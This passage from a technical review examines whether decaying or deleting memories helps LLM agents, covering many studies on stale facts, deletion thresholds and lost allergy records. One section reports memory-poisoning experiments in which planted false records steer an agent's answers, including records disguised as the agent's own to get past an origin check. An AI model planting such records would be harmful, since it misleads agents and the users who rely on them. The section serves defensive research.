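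A decay rule designed for short runs can also fail in longer ones. Lai (2026), in *CAMeR*, built a test with 76 invented memories and 100 rounds of queries, in which some subjects came up often and one never did. Under a forgetting curve like the one in *SuperLocalMemory V3.3*, the average weight of a memory fell to 0.036. Memories the system had used ended with a lower average (0.001) than memories it had never used (0.061).

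Recall refresh should leave used memories heavier than unused ones, the opposite of what Lai found. Lai attributes the reversal to the unused memories being older and having decayed for longer, but that should have made them lighter. The reversal may come from how Lai rebuilt the rule or timed the arrival of new memories, so it is weak evidence against the original system. The general fall in weights is easier to explain, since a memory with a strength of five rounds keeps only about two billionths of its weight after 100 rounds without use. Lai compared the forgetting rules only by these weights, and the test included no false memories.

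### Usefulness and origin

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, compared age-based deletion with keeping everything and added false records on purpose. Their system, CURATOR, manages the memory of agents on small devices such as robots, where space is limited. It gives each record the score

score = (value − λ × harm) / size

and deletes the lowest-scoring records when the memory is full. Value depends on how likely the agent is to retrieve the record, how much the record helps, and how well it condenses the original experience. Harm has two parts. The first is the risk that a record is too specific to apply to the current work. The second is the risk that it comes from an untrustworthy source, judged from whether it came from the agent itself, another agent or outside, how often it has been reinforced, and whether it reads like an injected instruction. The constant λ sets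 how much harm counts.

Wu and colleagues gave the small model Qwen2.5-3B sequences of tasks in which later episodes conflicted with earlier ones. Some tasks were vulnerable, meaning a stale or overly specific record could lead the agent to the wrong answer. In separate runs, they planted four false records written to steer the agent's answers to certain questions.

| Memory | All tasks correct | Vulnerable tasks correct | Planted records succeed |
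| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps everything; search prefers fresh records | 52.8% | 29.4% | 75% |
| Deletes the least recently used | 55.4% | 33.7% | 75% |
| Deletes by age | 55.6% | 32.9% | 75% |
| CURATOR without the check on origin | 60.4% | 41.7% | 75% |
| CURATOR | 60.5% | 42.0% | 0% |
| Keeps everything; search covers all of it | 62.1% | 46.8% | 100% |

Age-based deletion scored about three points higher than keeping everything, and its advantage was slightly larger on the vulnerable tasks. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which decay seems to have reduced the harm from bad records. The effect is small compared with the variation between runs, which was 8 to 9 points on all tasks and about twice that on the vulnerable ones. With a memory of the same size, CURATOR gained roughly three times as much as age-based deletion on the vulnerable tasks.

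The first row is also a weak test of keeping everything, because its search was already biased toward fresh records. When the search covered the whole memory, the agent that kept everything did better on both kinds of task than any agent that deleted records. So part of the apparent benefit of forgetting may come from compensating for a poor search. Wu and colleagues consider the full search impractical on a small device, and every planted record also succeeded under it.

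Neither deleting records by age nor scoring them by usefulness worked against the planted records. An attacker writes such a record to be useful on particular questions, so it gets a high score. CURATOR's measure of usefulness makes this worse. With no correct answers to compare against, CURATOR samples several answers from the model and counts a record as helpful if the answers agree with one another more often when the model has read it. A false record that leads the model to give the same wrong answer every time would count as very helpful.

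Adding the check on origin reduced the success rate of planted records from 75% to zero and left accuracy almost unchanged. The rate stayed at zero with two to fifteen planted records. Like the outside evidence in the experiments by Asadolahi and colleagues, a record's origin gives the system information that it can't get from the model's own answers.

The check can fail if a record's stated origin is wrong. When an attacker disguised fifteen planted records as the agent's own, up to 30% of attacks succeeded. An agent's own mistakes can pass the check without any disguise. The shop agent worked out the $100 limit for itself, so a check on origin would give it no particular reason to distrust the rule. Wu and colleagues measured the effects of false records from outside, but not those of false beliefs the agent had formed through its own work.

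### Agents that run for weeks

Errors that build up slowly would be easiest to see in an agent that works for weeks on open-ended tasks. No published experiment appears to have run such an agent with and without memory decay. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) presents a benchmark for how agents deteriorate as their histories grow, and says that checking its findings against real deployments lasting weeks is an "open frontier".

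The island experiment by Cloos and colleagues was open-ended but lasted only thirty hours, and it had no decay rule. The agents' memory files grew at a roughly steady rate, and the agents rarely deleted anything, so false entries were unlikely to disappear on their own. One agent did correct its own mistake. It had credited itself with a juggling marathon of 50 throws and catches, but when it checked the timing, it realized that the block had never really flown. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Cloos and colleagues think agents might catch more such errors by sharing their discoveries, because different agents tended to hold different false beliefs.

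The longest detailed account is Helwig's *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), which describes eight months spent developing a 633,000-line program with Claude Code. A decay step tidies the index of the agent's memory files at the start of each session. This was a single project with no comparison version, so it can't show what decay contributed. Helwig's measurements cover the last two months and mostly concern whether the memory software worked. They include 85 recorded failures in 78,933 runs of its maintenance scripts, but no count of false records.

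Helwig relied on other methods to keep mistakes out. The software proposed 340 decisions and failed approaches for long-term storage, and the agent and its operator reviewed them and kept 106. The agent also had to check any claim from an old document against the running code before acting on it. Even a correct record didn't always help. In three consecutive sessions early in the project, the agent proposed building a component that already existed, although the documents describing it were in the agent's context each time.

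Helwig has released the software along with a plan, fixed in advance, for switching off parts of it and measuring the effect. Another team could use it to run the missing comparison.

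## When age is a good sign that a memory is wrong

The case for decay is strongest for records that go out of date. A record that was true when the agent wrote it can become false only as time passes, so an older record is more likely to be wrong than a newer one of the same kind. How much more likely depends on how fast that kind of fact changes.

### How quickly facts change

Suppose that facts of some kind change at a constant rate h. A record that was true when written is then still true at age t with probability

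P(still true) = exp(−h × t)

The curve has the same shape as MemoryBank's, but its rate depends on how fast the world changes rather than on how often the agent has recalled the record.

This example uses three facts about a user and invented rates of change. On average, a one-time login code lasts ten minutes and the user moves to another city once every ten years. The user's birthplace never changes.

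| Age of the record | Login code still valid | Home city still right | Birthplace still right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 37% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 0.2% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 30 days | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 year | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| 10 years | 0% | 37% | 100% |

No single decay rate suits a login code, a home city and a birthplace. With a half-life of 30 days, the login code keeps 99.9% of its weight after an hour, though it has almost certainly expired. The home city keeps only 0.02% after a year, though it is probably still right. A rate fast enough for the code would also wipe out the birthplace within hours.

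A constant decay rate is also the wrong model for anything with a fixed date. In *Fortunate Recall*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) describe two dentist appointments that an agent recorded on the same day, one for later this week and one that took place a month ago. The records are the same age, so a formula based only on age can't tell them apart. A weight that only falls with age also can't represent a deadline, which matters more as it approaches. If a record contains a date, the program should use it.

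For other facts, a designer has to estimate h. *Not All Memories Age the Same* estimates it from the history of replaced facts. A simpler method is to have a language model sort each fact into a type and to give each type its own rate.

### Decay rates for different types of fact

Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, took this idea from western scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it. The birds recover worms after a short delay, but after a long one, when the worms have rotted, they go for peanuts instead. The researchers' memory system, ScrubJay-MEM, gives each record the weight

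U = V × exp(−π × t/τ)

where V is a base value, π is the record's perishability and τ is a time horizon. The ratio π/τ plays the part of h. A language model estimates both numbers when the system stores the record. If its output is unusable, the system falls back on keywords and these defaults:

| Type of record | π | τ | Resulting half-life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-lived, such as today's plans | 0.9 | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
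| About a current task | 0.6 | 24 hours | 28 hours |
| Instructions for doing something | 0.3 | 10 days | 23 days |
| General fact | About 0.1 | 45 days | About 310 days |

Bhandari and colleagues tested the system on 20 sets of 96 invented memories and asked 1,320 questions after delays of up to 60 sessions. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the right fact and correctly treated that fact as current or outdated. Removing the decay lowered accuracy from 37.1% to 35.8%, but the score for handling outdated facts stayed at 82.3%.

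Their case for decay rests on a different measure, which they call the generalization gap:

GenGap = A(short) + A(long) − 2 × A(medium)

A is accuracy after a short delay (3 to 5 sessions), a medium one (8 to 12) or a long one (20 to 25). The measure is meant to test whether a system works at a delay it wasn't calibrated on, so the medium delay was kept out of calibration. Removing decay cut the gap from +10.8 points to +1.9, and Bhandari and colleagues treat the higher figure as better.

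The printed formula implies the opposite. If accuracy were 40% after the short delay, 30% after the medium one and 36% after the long one, the gap would be +16, even though the system did worst at the medium delay, the unfamiliar one. Either the formula's sign is reversed or decay lowered accuracy at the medium delay. In any case, a high value doesn't indicate good memory, since random answers scored +7.1 and a language model with no access to the memories scored +18.1, the highest of all.

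The rate-of-change model predicts that decay helps with short-lived facts. After 20 to 25 sessions, accuracy on these facts was 78% with decay and 67% without it, but after 40 to 60 sessions the difference was only two points.

Age was more useful when a language model could read it. A model that answered from ordinary search results got 62.7% of the questions right. It got 67.2% right when its prompt also gave the age of each memory and explained how quickly different types of fact go out of date. That 4.5-point gain is larger than the 1.3 points from decay, and it doesn't require hiding or deleting any memories. But each figure comes from a single run, and a small language model graded the answers.

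### How much weight to give decay

Mullick and Tüzün's system, also called Fortunate Recall, sorts personal facts into eleven categories. Half-lives run from 19 days for facts about identity and relationships down to 4 days for practical arrangements. In its simplest form, the search score is

score = α × activation + (1 − α) × similarity

Activation is what remains of a record after decay, so a higher α means a stronger preference for fresh records. (In the formula from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, α was the weight on similarity.)

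The half-lives can't be estimates of how long such facts stay true. The memory of a user's occupation has a half-life of 19 days, so it loses 96% of its activation in three months. In the simulated lives that Mullick and Tüzün used for testing, only 18.6% of the recorded attributes were updated in about 17 months.

They had started with a wider and more realistic range of decay rates, in which identity facts had a half-life of about 290 days and practical arrangements one of about nine hours. Identity facts then took 64% of the top five places in search results, whatever the question. Reducing the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates from 800 to 5.3 lowered that share to about 30%. The problem arises because activation is added to similarity, so a fact that is almost certainly still true, such as the user's birthplace, can rank highly even when the question is about lunch.

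When decay had a light weight (α = 0.1), the choice of decay rates hardly affected the ranking. The original, intermediate and final ranges of rates scored 0.559, 0.571 and 0.566, where 1 means that the right record always comes first. Setting α to 0.3 for every category badly hurt results on some questions, and the pass rate on those about specific numbers, such as a user's rent, fell to 12.5%.

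Suppose an old note of the rent has a similarity of 0.9 and an activation near zero, while a newer, less relevant note has a similarity of 0.8 and an activation of 0.9. The old note ranks higher only if α is below 0.1. But keeping last month's flight below this month's may need a much higher α. Mullick and Tüzün paired each of 54 cases in which an old fact had to stay on top with each of 29 in which an old fact had to drop. In 99.8% of the pairings, no single α worked for both cases. Their system therefore uses a separate α for each category, from 0.05 for money to 0.40 for practical arrangements.

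Whether type-specific rates improve answers depends on the test. On LongMemEval, a standard set of questions about past chats, Mullick and Tüzün compared their eleven categories with a single rate and with three broad types borrowed from psychology. All three schemes found the right record for 32.1% of the questions. No difference in their tests was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers make several comparisons. Only about a third of LongMemEval's questions involve facts that change.

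Mullick and Tüzün then wrote LifecycleBench, a set of 516 questions in which the right answer depends on whether a fact is still current. The system passed 72.9% of them with category-specific decay and 66.5% with one rate for everything, a difference too large to be chance. This is good evidence that several rates work better than one, but it doesn't show that they work better than no decay, because both versions had decay.

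### How often agents use outdated records

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, built a benchmark that deducts points for using a fact that no longer holds. They simulated ten people who talked to an assistant for a week, a month or three months. Over three months, each person had about 2,000 conversations and made about 1,170 changes to what the assistant should remember. Updates and deletions made up 37% of those changes.

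Each question comes with a list of facts that the answer must include and a list of outdated ones that it must leave out. The score is

FAMA = max(0, M − λ × (1 − F))

where M is the share of required facts that the answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the fraction of all the listed facts that are outdated. Suppose a question has three required facts and one outdated one. An answer that mentions all four scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, whereas a test that checked only for the required facts would give it full marks.

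Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems on three tasks, each scored up to 100 points: recalling facts, reasoning about them and making recommendations. As histories grew longer between the weekly and quarterly tests, the average total for including required facts fell from 147 to 103 points, and the average penalty for using outdated facts rose from 18 to 29.5.

The penalty can change which system looks best. In the monthly test, a system called Nemori included fewer required facts than MemoryOS or A-Mem, but it finished ahead of both because it lost only about half as many points for outdated facts.

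To find the causes, Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong answers for each kind of task. Outdated preferences explained 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. In one case, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, and the agent suggested a historical biography. But 18 of the 25 recall errors and all 25 reasoning errors came from finding only part of the relevant information. Stronger decay might have improved the recommendations, but it could easily have made recall and reasoning worse. Uddin and colleagues didn't test any system with and without decay, so their results don't show whether it would help.

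### Replacing a record instead of letting it fade

Under supersession, the system keeps the user's home city at full strength until a newer record gives a different city, then marks the old record as replaced. This doesn't require an estimate of h.

Mullick and Tüzün measured how well decay ranks current records above the ones they replaced, using 73 pairs. Within a pair, the similarity scores differed by a median of 0.06, while the activations differed by a median of about three ten-billionths because both records had decayed almost to zero. For decay to put the current record first, α would typically have had to be 0.9998, and at that setting the user's question would barely affect the search. Marking the old record as replaced avoids the problem, since the system only has to identify which of the two is newer.

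They also tried a version of their system without decay or categories that kept supersession, expiry dates and a filter for statements the user had taken back. Its accuracy differed from the full system's by only 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But the full system made up fewer answers (12.0% against 24.2%), mostly because it declined to answer more often. The reduced version also lacked the category-based search, so decay may have contributed little to the improvement.

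Supersession can also introduce errors. On BEAM, a benchmark that other researchers built, the full system answered 131 of 280 questions correctly, and a version with all of these mechanisms switched off answered 135. The simpler version did better mainly on questions about updated facts. Mullick and Tüzün examined the 12 such questions on which the two versions disagreed. In 10 of them, the system had defined an attribute too broadly, so a newer record about something else had replaced the current value.

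Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, tested replacement and deletion more directly. In each case of the benchmark, ForgetEval, the memory system stores some facts and then receives an instruction to replace, release or delete one. The system passes if the needed text appears in the first ten search results and the forbidden text doesn't. In the cases Yang calls "decay", the system is explicitly told to release an expired fact, such as a used login code, so they don't test memories that fade with time.

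On 1,000 simple cases, two of the systems passed more than 99%. Yang also assembled 385 harder ones, with these pass rates:

| What makes the case hard | Lethe | Mem0 | LangGraph | Lethe with a language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A series of dated updates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Old and new facts worded very differently | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| The same identifier in another format | 5% | 47% | 5% | 92% |
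| The same name in another script | 0% | 55% | 3% | 100% |
| Two facts in one sentence, one of them outdated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| All 385 cases | 63.4% | 68.3% | 62.9% | 91.7% |

The last column shows results when a language model works out which stored records each instruction affects. Adding the same step to LangGraph's memory store raised its result to 93.2%, so the benefit isn't limited to Lethe. That matters because Yang built Lethe. The extra step cost about 17 cents for the whole set.

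Systems can therefore replace outdated records quite reliably once they are told to. ForgetEval always includes that instruction, but real conversations often don't. In *STALE*, where users never announced the change, the best model answered little more than half the questions correctly. Systems can miss even explicit cancellations. Mullick and Tüzün's system detected only 19 of the 40 they had written into their conversations.

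Decay is useful when a fact changes and nobody tells the agent. If a user moves house and never mentions it, no new record replaces the old address, and the record's age is the only warning the agent has. The agent could sensibly ask the user before relying on an old address, since deleting all old addresses would also lose the correct ones of users who haven't moved.

Decay doesn't necessarily help when the newer record does arrive. Bhandari and colleagues tested ScrubJay-MEM on questions in which later statements override earlier ones. It scored 7.6 out of 100 on the simpler questions, compared with 21.5 for an ordinary keyword search. They think decay hid facts the task needed, but they didn't run the test without decay to check.

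### When the newest record is the false one

Both decay and supersession favour the newer of two conflicting records, which is right if the world has changed but not if the newer record is a mistake the agent has just made.

The rate of change gives a way to weigh the two possibilities. Suppose the older record was true when the agent wrote it, t ago, and that a new record is wrong with probability ε. If the two conflict, and ignoring the chance that both are now wrong, the odds in favour of the new one are

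(1 − e^(−ht)) × (1 − ε) / (e^(−ht) × ε)

The numerator is the chance that the fact changed and the agent recorded it correctly. The denominator is the chance that nothing changed and the agent made an error. With ε at 2%, and the rates from the earlier example, the results are:

| Older record | Chance that the newer record is right |
| --- | --- |
| Login code, 1 hour old | More than 99.9% |
| Home city, 1 year old | 84% |
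| Home city, 30 days old | 29% |
| Birthplace, any age | 0% |

If an agent recorded a user's home city last month and now records a different one, it has probably misunderstood something, perhaps by treating a holiday as a move. A rule that trusts the newest record would then discard the right city. The same rule would replace a true birthplace with a false one every time the two conflicted. FadeMem weakens the older record more when the age gap is larger, which makes sense for a home city but not for a birthplace.

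As a partial safeguard, Fortunate Recall replaces a record only when the new statement is definite. For example, "moved to London" replaces a home in Istanbul, but "thinking about moving to London" leaves both records active. This rule wouldn't stop a mistake that the agent states confidently, as the shop agent did with its $100 limit.

Allowing for mistakes also changes the formula at the start of this section. If a share ε of records are wrong when written, and a wrong record doesn't later become true, the chance that a record of age t is true is

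P(true) = (1 − ε) × exp(−h × t)

Age affects only the second factor. For a fact that never changes, the chance that the record is true is still 1 − ε after ten years, so deleting the oldest records would remove the same share of true records as false ones.

Age can be evidence that a record is true. Suppose that 5% of records about unchanging facts start out false, and that someone finds and removes each false one after 100 days on average. Only about 1.9% of the records that survive for 100 days are false, so deleting the oldest records would remove the most reliable part of the memory. In the shop, nobody checks the rule about the $100 limit, so its age is not evidence for or against it.

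## True information lost to forgetting

A decay rule based on use is most likely to remove true records that the agent seldom needs. Losing these records is often harmless, but important decisions depend on some of them. A user may mention a penicillin allergy once and ask about antibiotics a year later. A tax deadline matters for a few days each year. A service may issue a login token at the start of a long job and require it again at the end.

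### Rarely needed facts

Suppose an agent deletes any record it hasn't retrieved for 30 days, and that its need for each record arises at random. If it needs a note on the user's lunch preferences once a week on average, the chance that any one gap between uses exceeds 30 days is e^(−30/7), or 1.4%. If it needs a note on the user's allergy once a year on average, the chance that it deletes the note before first using it is e^(−30/365), or 92%. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a memory that evicts records by age or capacity loses a project deadline and keeps a note about lunch. When the user asks for the deadline, the agent answers that it doesn't know.

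Decay based on use tracks how likely the agent is to need a record, but it leaves out Anderson and Schooler's G, the gain from retrieving the record. For an allergy, that gain is very large. An importance score could stand in for G, but FadeMem's score has no term for the consequences of missing a fact. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for health assistants, treats severe allergies and dangerous drug combinations as facts that a memory must never lose. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, warns that deleting the least recently used records can remove rarely used knowledge that a correct decision depends on.

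Average accuracy can hide this kind of loss. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) simulated nine weeks of chats and emails for six users and tested several memory systems at weeks 3, 6 and 9. One system kept a summary page and removed low-priority material when the page was full. Between weeks 3 and 9, its overall accuracy fell only from 81.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on facts from the earliest weeks fell from 96.3% to 72.2%. The removals caused this loss, since an agent that read the entire history answered 160 of 162 questions about those facts correctly. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, deleting memories for disuse had only a small effect on average accuracy, but that average could hide a similar loss.

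Keeping a record doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it. In Spencer's test, search over an unlimited store also became worse at finding early facts, falling from 88.9% to 70.4%, because newer records on similar subjects crowded out the old ones. Supersession also caused a loss when one system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, then replaced it with a record of a passing cold.

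Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, tested a different kind of memory, the cache in which a language model stores intermediate results so that it needn't process the same text again. The researchers wrote 100 conversations in which a user made everyday requests and mentioned two important facts in passing, such as a drug allergy and an emergency contact. With the full cache, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled 97% of these facts. The researchers tried five rules for shrinking the cache to 20% of its size. Some kept recent text, and others kept the text weighted most heavily by the model's attention mechanism. Recall fell to between 0% and 1%.

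The rules failed because they had to choose what to keep before the user asked the question. When they were given the question first, the best rule preserved 87% of the facts. A decay rule also has to choose in advance. Keeping more of the cache helped, but one rule had to keep 80% of it to reach 96.5% recall. In a separate test, the model wrote lasting facts into a text list, but the allergy could be recovered from the list only 51% of the time because the model often failed to write it down.

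### When deletion is worth the risk

Deleting a record can go wrong in one way and keeping it in another. A false drop removes a record that is true and needed, while a false keep leaves a false or outdated record in use. Let D be the cost of a false drop, K the cost of a false keep, and p the probability that the record is false or outdated. Keeping the record costs p × K on average, and deleting it costs (1 − p) × D. Deletion is therefore cheaper only if

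p > D / (K + D)

If dropping a true record does twice as much harm as keeping a false one, the agent should drop a record only when the probability that it is false exceeds two thirds. It should therefore keep a record that is 60% likely to be false. The threshold rises to 91% if dropping a true record does 10 times as much harm, and to 99% if it does 100 times as much.

The threshold can also be low. If the shop agent forgets a real payment limit, it has one payment rejected, but if it keeps believing in a false limit, it may lose a supplier. If D is a quarter of K, the threshold is 20%, so the agent should drop the rule and try a large payment even if it is 75% sure the limit exists.

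How often the agent needs a record makes no difference to this threshold. Suppose the need arises f times a year, and each time a false keep costs k and a false drop costs d. Then K = f × k and D = f × d, and f cancels out. Disuse justifies deletion only when keeping a record has a cost of its own, such as storage or clutter in search results. If that cost is s, the threshold becomes

p > (D − s) / (K + D)

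If the agent rarely needs a record, D may be smaller than s, in which case the agent should delete the record even if it is certainly true. This justifies deleting old small talk to save space, but not a record of an allergy, because one failure there can do so much harm that D stays large.

The threshold also gives an age at which deletion makes sense, if facts of a given kind change at a constant rate h and a share ε of records are wrong from the start:

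t > (1/h) × ln((1 − ε) × (K + D) / K)

With ε at 2% and D = 2K, the logarithm is about 1.08. An agent should therefore delete a login code after about 11 minutes if such codes last ten minutes on average, and a home city after about 11 years if people stay in one city for ten years on average. It should never delete a birthplace just because the record is old.

Keeping outdated facts can also cause errors. In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) kept every source record in an archive and hid replaced facts only for questions about the present. Leaving the replaced facts visible lowered accuracy by 23 to 33 percentage points on three sets of questions.

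### Deleting records on an unreliable judgement

Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, measured how both mistakes affect an agent's answers. The main test has 530 questions built from templates. Each question comes with about ten memories, several of them irrelevant, and every memory has a label such as current, replaced or expired. In one example, Jamie says "I work remote" and later reports switching to an office. The model sees either all the memories without labels, or only those left after a program deletes the ones labelled replaced or expired. For questions about the past, the program keeps historical facts.

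With correct labels, deletion raised accuracy on the 530 questions from 60.0% to 77.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 55.8% to 76.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 58.3% to 81.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Vinayaka then took 204 of the questions and replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones chosen at random. The table shows how much deletion changed accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | All labels correct | About half the labels wrong | Label accuracy at which deletion stops helping |
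| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | +18.6 | −18.1 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +18.6 | −17.6 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +23.0 | −17.6 | 69% |

The same rule's effect went from a large benefit to an equally large loss as the labels got worse. Vinayaka warns against treating the figures in the last column as general thresholds, because a wrong label does much more damage when it removes the one fact a question needs.

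A further experiment tested the two mistakes separately, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and 150 questions. When 20% of the relevant labels were wrong, deletion raised accuracy by 18.0 points if the errors only caused false keeps, but by 4.7 points if they only caused false drops. At 40%, deletion raised accuracy by 10.7 points with false keeps but lowered it by 3.3 points with false drops. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

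These results allow a rough estimate of D and K. If deletion with correct labels would also have raised the score on these 150 questions by 18.6 points, then at 40% corruption the false drops lowered the score by about 22 points and the false keeps by about 8. D would then be about 2.8 times K, and the threshold would be 73%. The ratio applies to short factual questions where every wrong answer counts the same, so it could be far higher for medical facts.

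Keeping everything and showing the labels was also risky. With GPT-4o-mini, this approach gained 15.7 points when the labels were correct and lost 11.8 when about half were wrong, because the wrong labels led the model to outdated facts. Vinayaka also tried choosing between deletion and no deletion based on which did better on a sample of questions with known answers. Across six levels of label error, this scored 65.5% on the remaining questions, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for never deleting. Always deleting beat never deleting on average only because the labels were fairly good at half of the error levels.

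Unreliable judgements also reduced accuracy on MemoryAgentBench, a published benchmark. On questions that required two linked facts, the program often mistook separate facts for versions of the same one and deleted those that seemed older, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 9% to 4%. After Vinayaka changed how the program grouped facts, deletion raised accuracy from 14% to 28%. However, Vinayaka had used the same questions to adjust the instructions, and the gain on a fresh sample of single-fact and linked-fact questions was only three points, which was inconclusive.

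Vinayaka's program deletes memories according to a label that marks whether they are still true, whereas decay deletes them according to age or use. The harm from a wrong deletion should be the same under decay, because either way the agent lacks a fact it needs. But the error rates don't apply to decay, because Vinayaka spread the errors at random, while decay based on use wrongly deletes mainly facts that are rarely needed. Age can partly substitute for a good label, but only for facts that go out of date.

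### When an agent loses a detail partway through a job

*Learning What Not to Forget* (Lia and Mazumder, 2026) directly tested removing information by age from the history an agent builds up during a single task. The agent used GPT-4.1-mini and was tested on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. Under the recency rule, once the history grew too long, the agent kept only its instructions and its last five steps.

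Their own system, LRE, also kept a limited amount of older text. A small statistical model chose the steps the agent was likely to need again. Lia and Mazumder trained this model on logs from 90 other tasks, counting a step as needed if it introduced an identifier, such as a login token, that at least three later steps reused. A third method had a language model summarize the older steps.

| What the agent kept | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average steps |
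| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 44.0% | 57.9% | 43.8% | 31.7% | 19.1 |
| Last five steps | 34.5% | 59.6% | 27.1% | 17.5% | 30.6 |
| Last five steps and selected older ones | 41.1% | 73.7% | 37.5% | 14.3% | 21.8 |
| Last step and a summary | 26.2% | 57.9% | 16.7% | 4.8% | 33.5 |

Removal by age did not reduce performance on easy tasks but lowered it by 16.7 percentage points on medium ones. In one task, the agent had to request $28 from the user's roommate through the payment app Venmo. Removal by age repeatedly deleted the login token from the agent's history, so it spent 33 of its 49 steps logging in again and reached the step limit without finishing. When the agent used a summary instead, the summary also omitted the exact token, and the agent spent 34 of 49 steps logging in. With LRE, the agent kept the token and finished in 18 steps.

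LRE alone solved this task and 13 others. However, the agent with the full history also failed all 14, so lost details can't explain every difference. LRE also kept more text than the recency rule, so it is hard to separate the benefit of choosing well from the benefit of remembering more. On hard tasks, the recency rule did slightly better. Removal by age reduced success more with another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Its success rate on the medium tasks was 45.8% with the full history, 29.2% with LRE and 10.4% with the recency rule.

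Lia and Mazumder also measured how well age predicts which parts of a long conversation are needed to answer a later question. They scored each rule by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen needed part above a randomly chosen unneeded one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Recency scored 0.527 on LongMemEval and 0.478 on LoCoMo. MemoryBank's curve scored the same, because without any recalls it ranks memories only by age. LRE scored 0.708 and 0.829.

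Even so, forgetting by age didn't always produce worse answers. When the agent kept only the most recent fifth of each history, its score on LoCoMo fell from 23.3 to 10.0, but its score on LongMemEval rose from 24.2 to 27.6. Lia and Mazumder suggest that the full LongMemEval histories were so long that the useful parts were hard to find.

LRE could learn to discard information that matters for safety, such as a user's allergy. Its training treats information as unneeded if the agent never refers to it again, but an agent may obey a constraint that the user stated once without ever mentioning it.

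### Admitting a gap or inventing an answer

The harm from forgetting true information depends on what the agent does next. If an agent loses a login token, a failed request reveals the problem. But if it forgets a user's drug allergy, no error alerts it, and it may recommend the wrong drug if it doesn't ask about allergies.

In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's answers as its memories aged. They used *HaluMem* (2025), a set of long simulated conversations with questions about the user. After each session, they trained a small addition to the parameters of Qwen3.5-9B so that it could answer without reading any notes. They asked each question as soon as the conversation made it answerable, and repeated it up to 100 sessions later if the history was long enough. A judge marked each answer as correct, wrong or omitted, where omitted means the model didn't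 supply the requested fact.

| Sessions since the question first arose | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Omitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,438 | 59.9% | 33.0% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 1,052 | 39.0% | 49.8% | 11.2% |
| 60 | 593 | 33.6% | 57.2% | 9.3% |
| 100 | 178 | 32.6% | 51.7% | 15.7% |

As the model forgot, it mostly gave wrong answers instead of saying that it didn't know. Wrong answers rose from 33.0% to 51.7%, while omissions rose from 7.1% to 15.7%. The model made up answers somewhat less often than these figures suggest, because the judge sometimes marked a valid refusal as wrong. On questions about facts the user had never given, such refusals made up about a fifth of the answers marked wrong. Only 178 questions remained at 100 sessions, so the results at that point may also reflect a different mix of questions.

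This memory was in the model's parameters, not in written records. Fang and colleagues point out that a model reading a text store can detect when a search returns nothing relevant, but it can't inspect its own parameters for a missing fact. On questions about facts the user had never given, a text system answered appropriately 89.1% of the time, and memory in the parameters 81.7%. The text system's overall accuracy also fell less with age, from 47.8% to 36.5%. Fang and colleagues didn't report how its errors divided between wrong answers and omissions as the questions aged.

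The original *HaluMem* tests provide the closest measurement for text stores, although they varied how many facts were missing, not how old they were. When the researchers added a large amount of irrelevant conversation to each user's history, the memory system Mem0 recorded 3.2% of the facts it should have, down from 42.9%. Omissions rose from 27.8% to 54.6%, while wrong answers fell slightly, from 19.2% to 17.3%. With most of the records missing, the model (GPT-4o) usually replied that it lacked the information. Zhu and colleagues found the same with their shrunken cache. Of the 198 failed responses, 196 were requests for the user to supply the fact again, and none contained an invented drug or contact.

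Other text systems made mostly confident errors. In Spencer's nine-week test, 62.7% of the errors from a plain search over stored records were specific wrong answers, and the rest were refusals to answer. The most accurate memory system gave fewer wrong answers overall, but they made up 93.9% of its errors. These figures cover every kind of error, including misread records, so they don't isolate the effect of forgetting.

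Whether a model answers wrongly or admits ignorance after a record is lost may depend on which related records remain. If nothing relevant is left, the model can notice the gap, but if an old value or a similar fact remains, it can answer with that instead. *MedCache* (2026), a study of memory for clinical agents, supports this explanation. Invented answers made up only 11.7% of errors with Mem0 and 11.4% with another system, MemGPT, and the most common failure was using an outdated value. Recall refresh could cause this failure if it kept a patient's old dose while a newer note faded. No published experiment appears to have let records fade from a text store under a decay rule and counted both wrong answers and admissions of ignorance.

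The break-even threshold could change considerably depending on how often the agent asks the user after forgetting, instead of inventing an answer. Suppose that asking a user to repeat an allergy does 1 unit of harm, inventing an answer does 1,000, and keeping a false allergy on file does 5. If the agent asks 99% of the time, the expected harm from forgetting a true record (D) is about 11, and the agent should delete the record if it is more than 69% likely to be false. If the agent asks only half the time, D is about 500 and the threshold rises to 99%.

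## Losing the record that an error occurred

A false record is also evidence that the agent made a mistake. If decay removes the shop agent's rule about the $100 limit, the agent has no record of that mistake and could draw the same conclusion from the next timeout.

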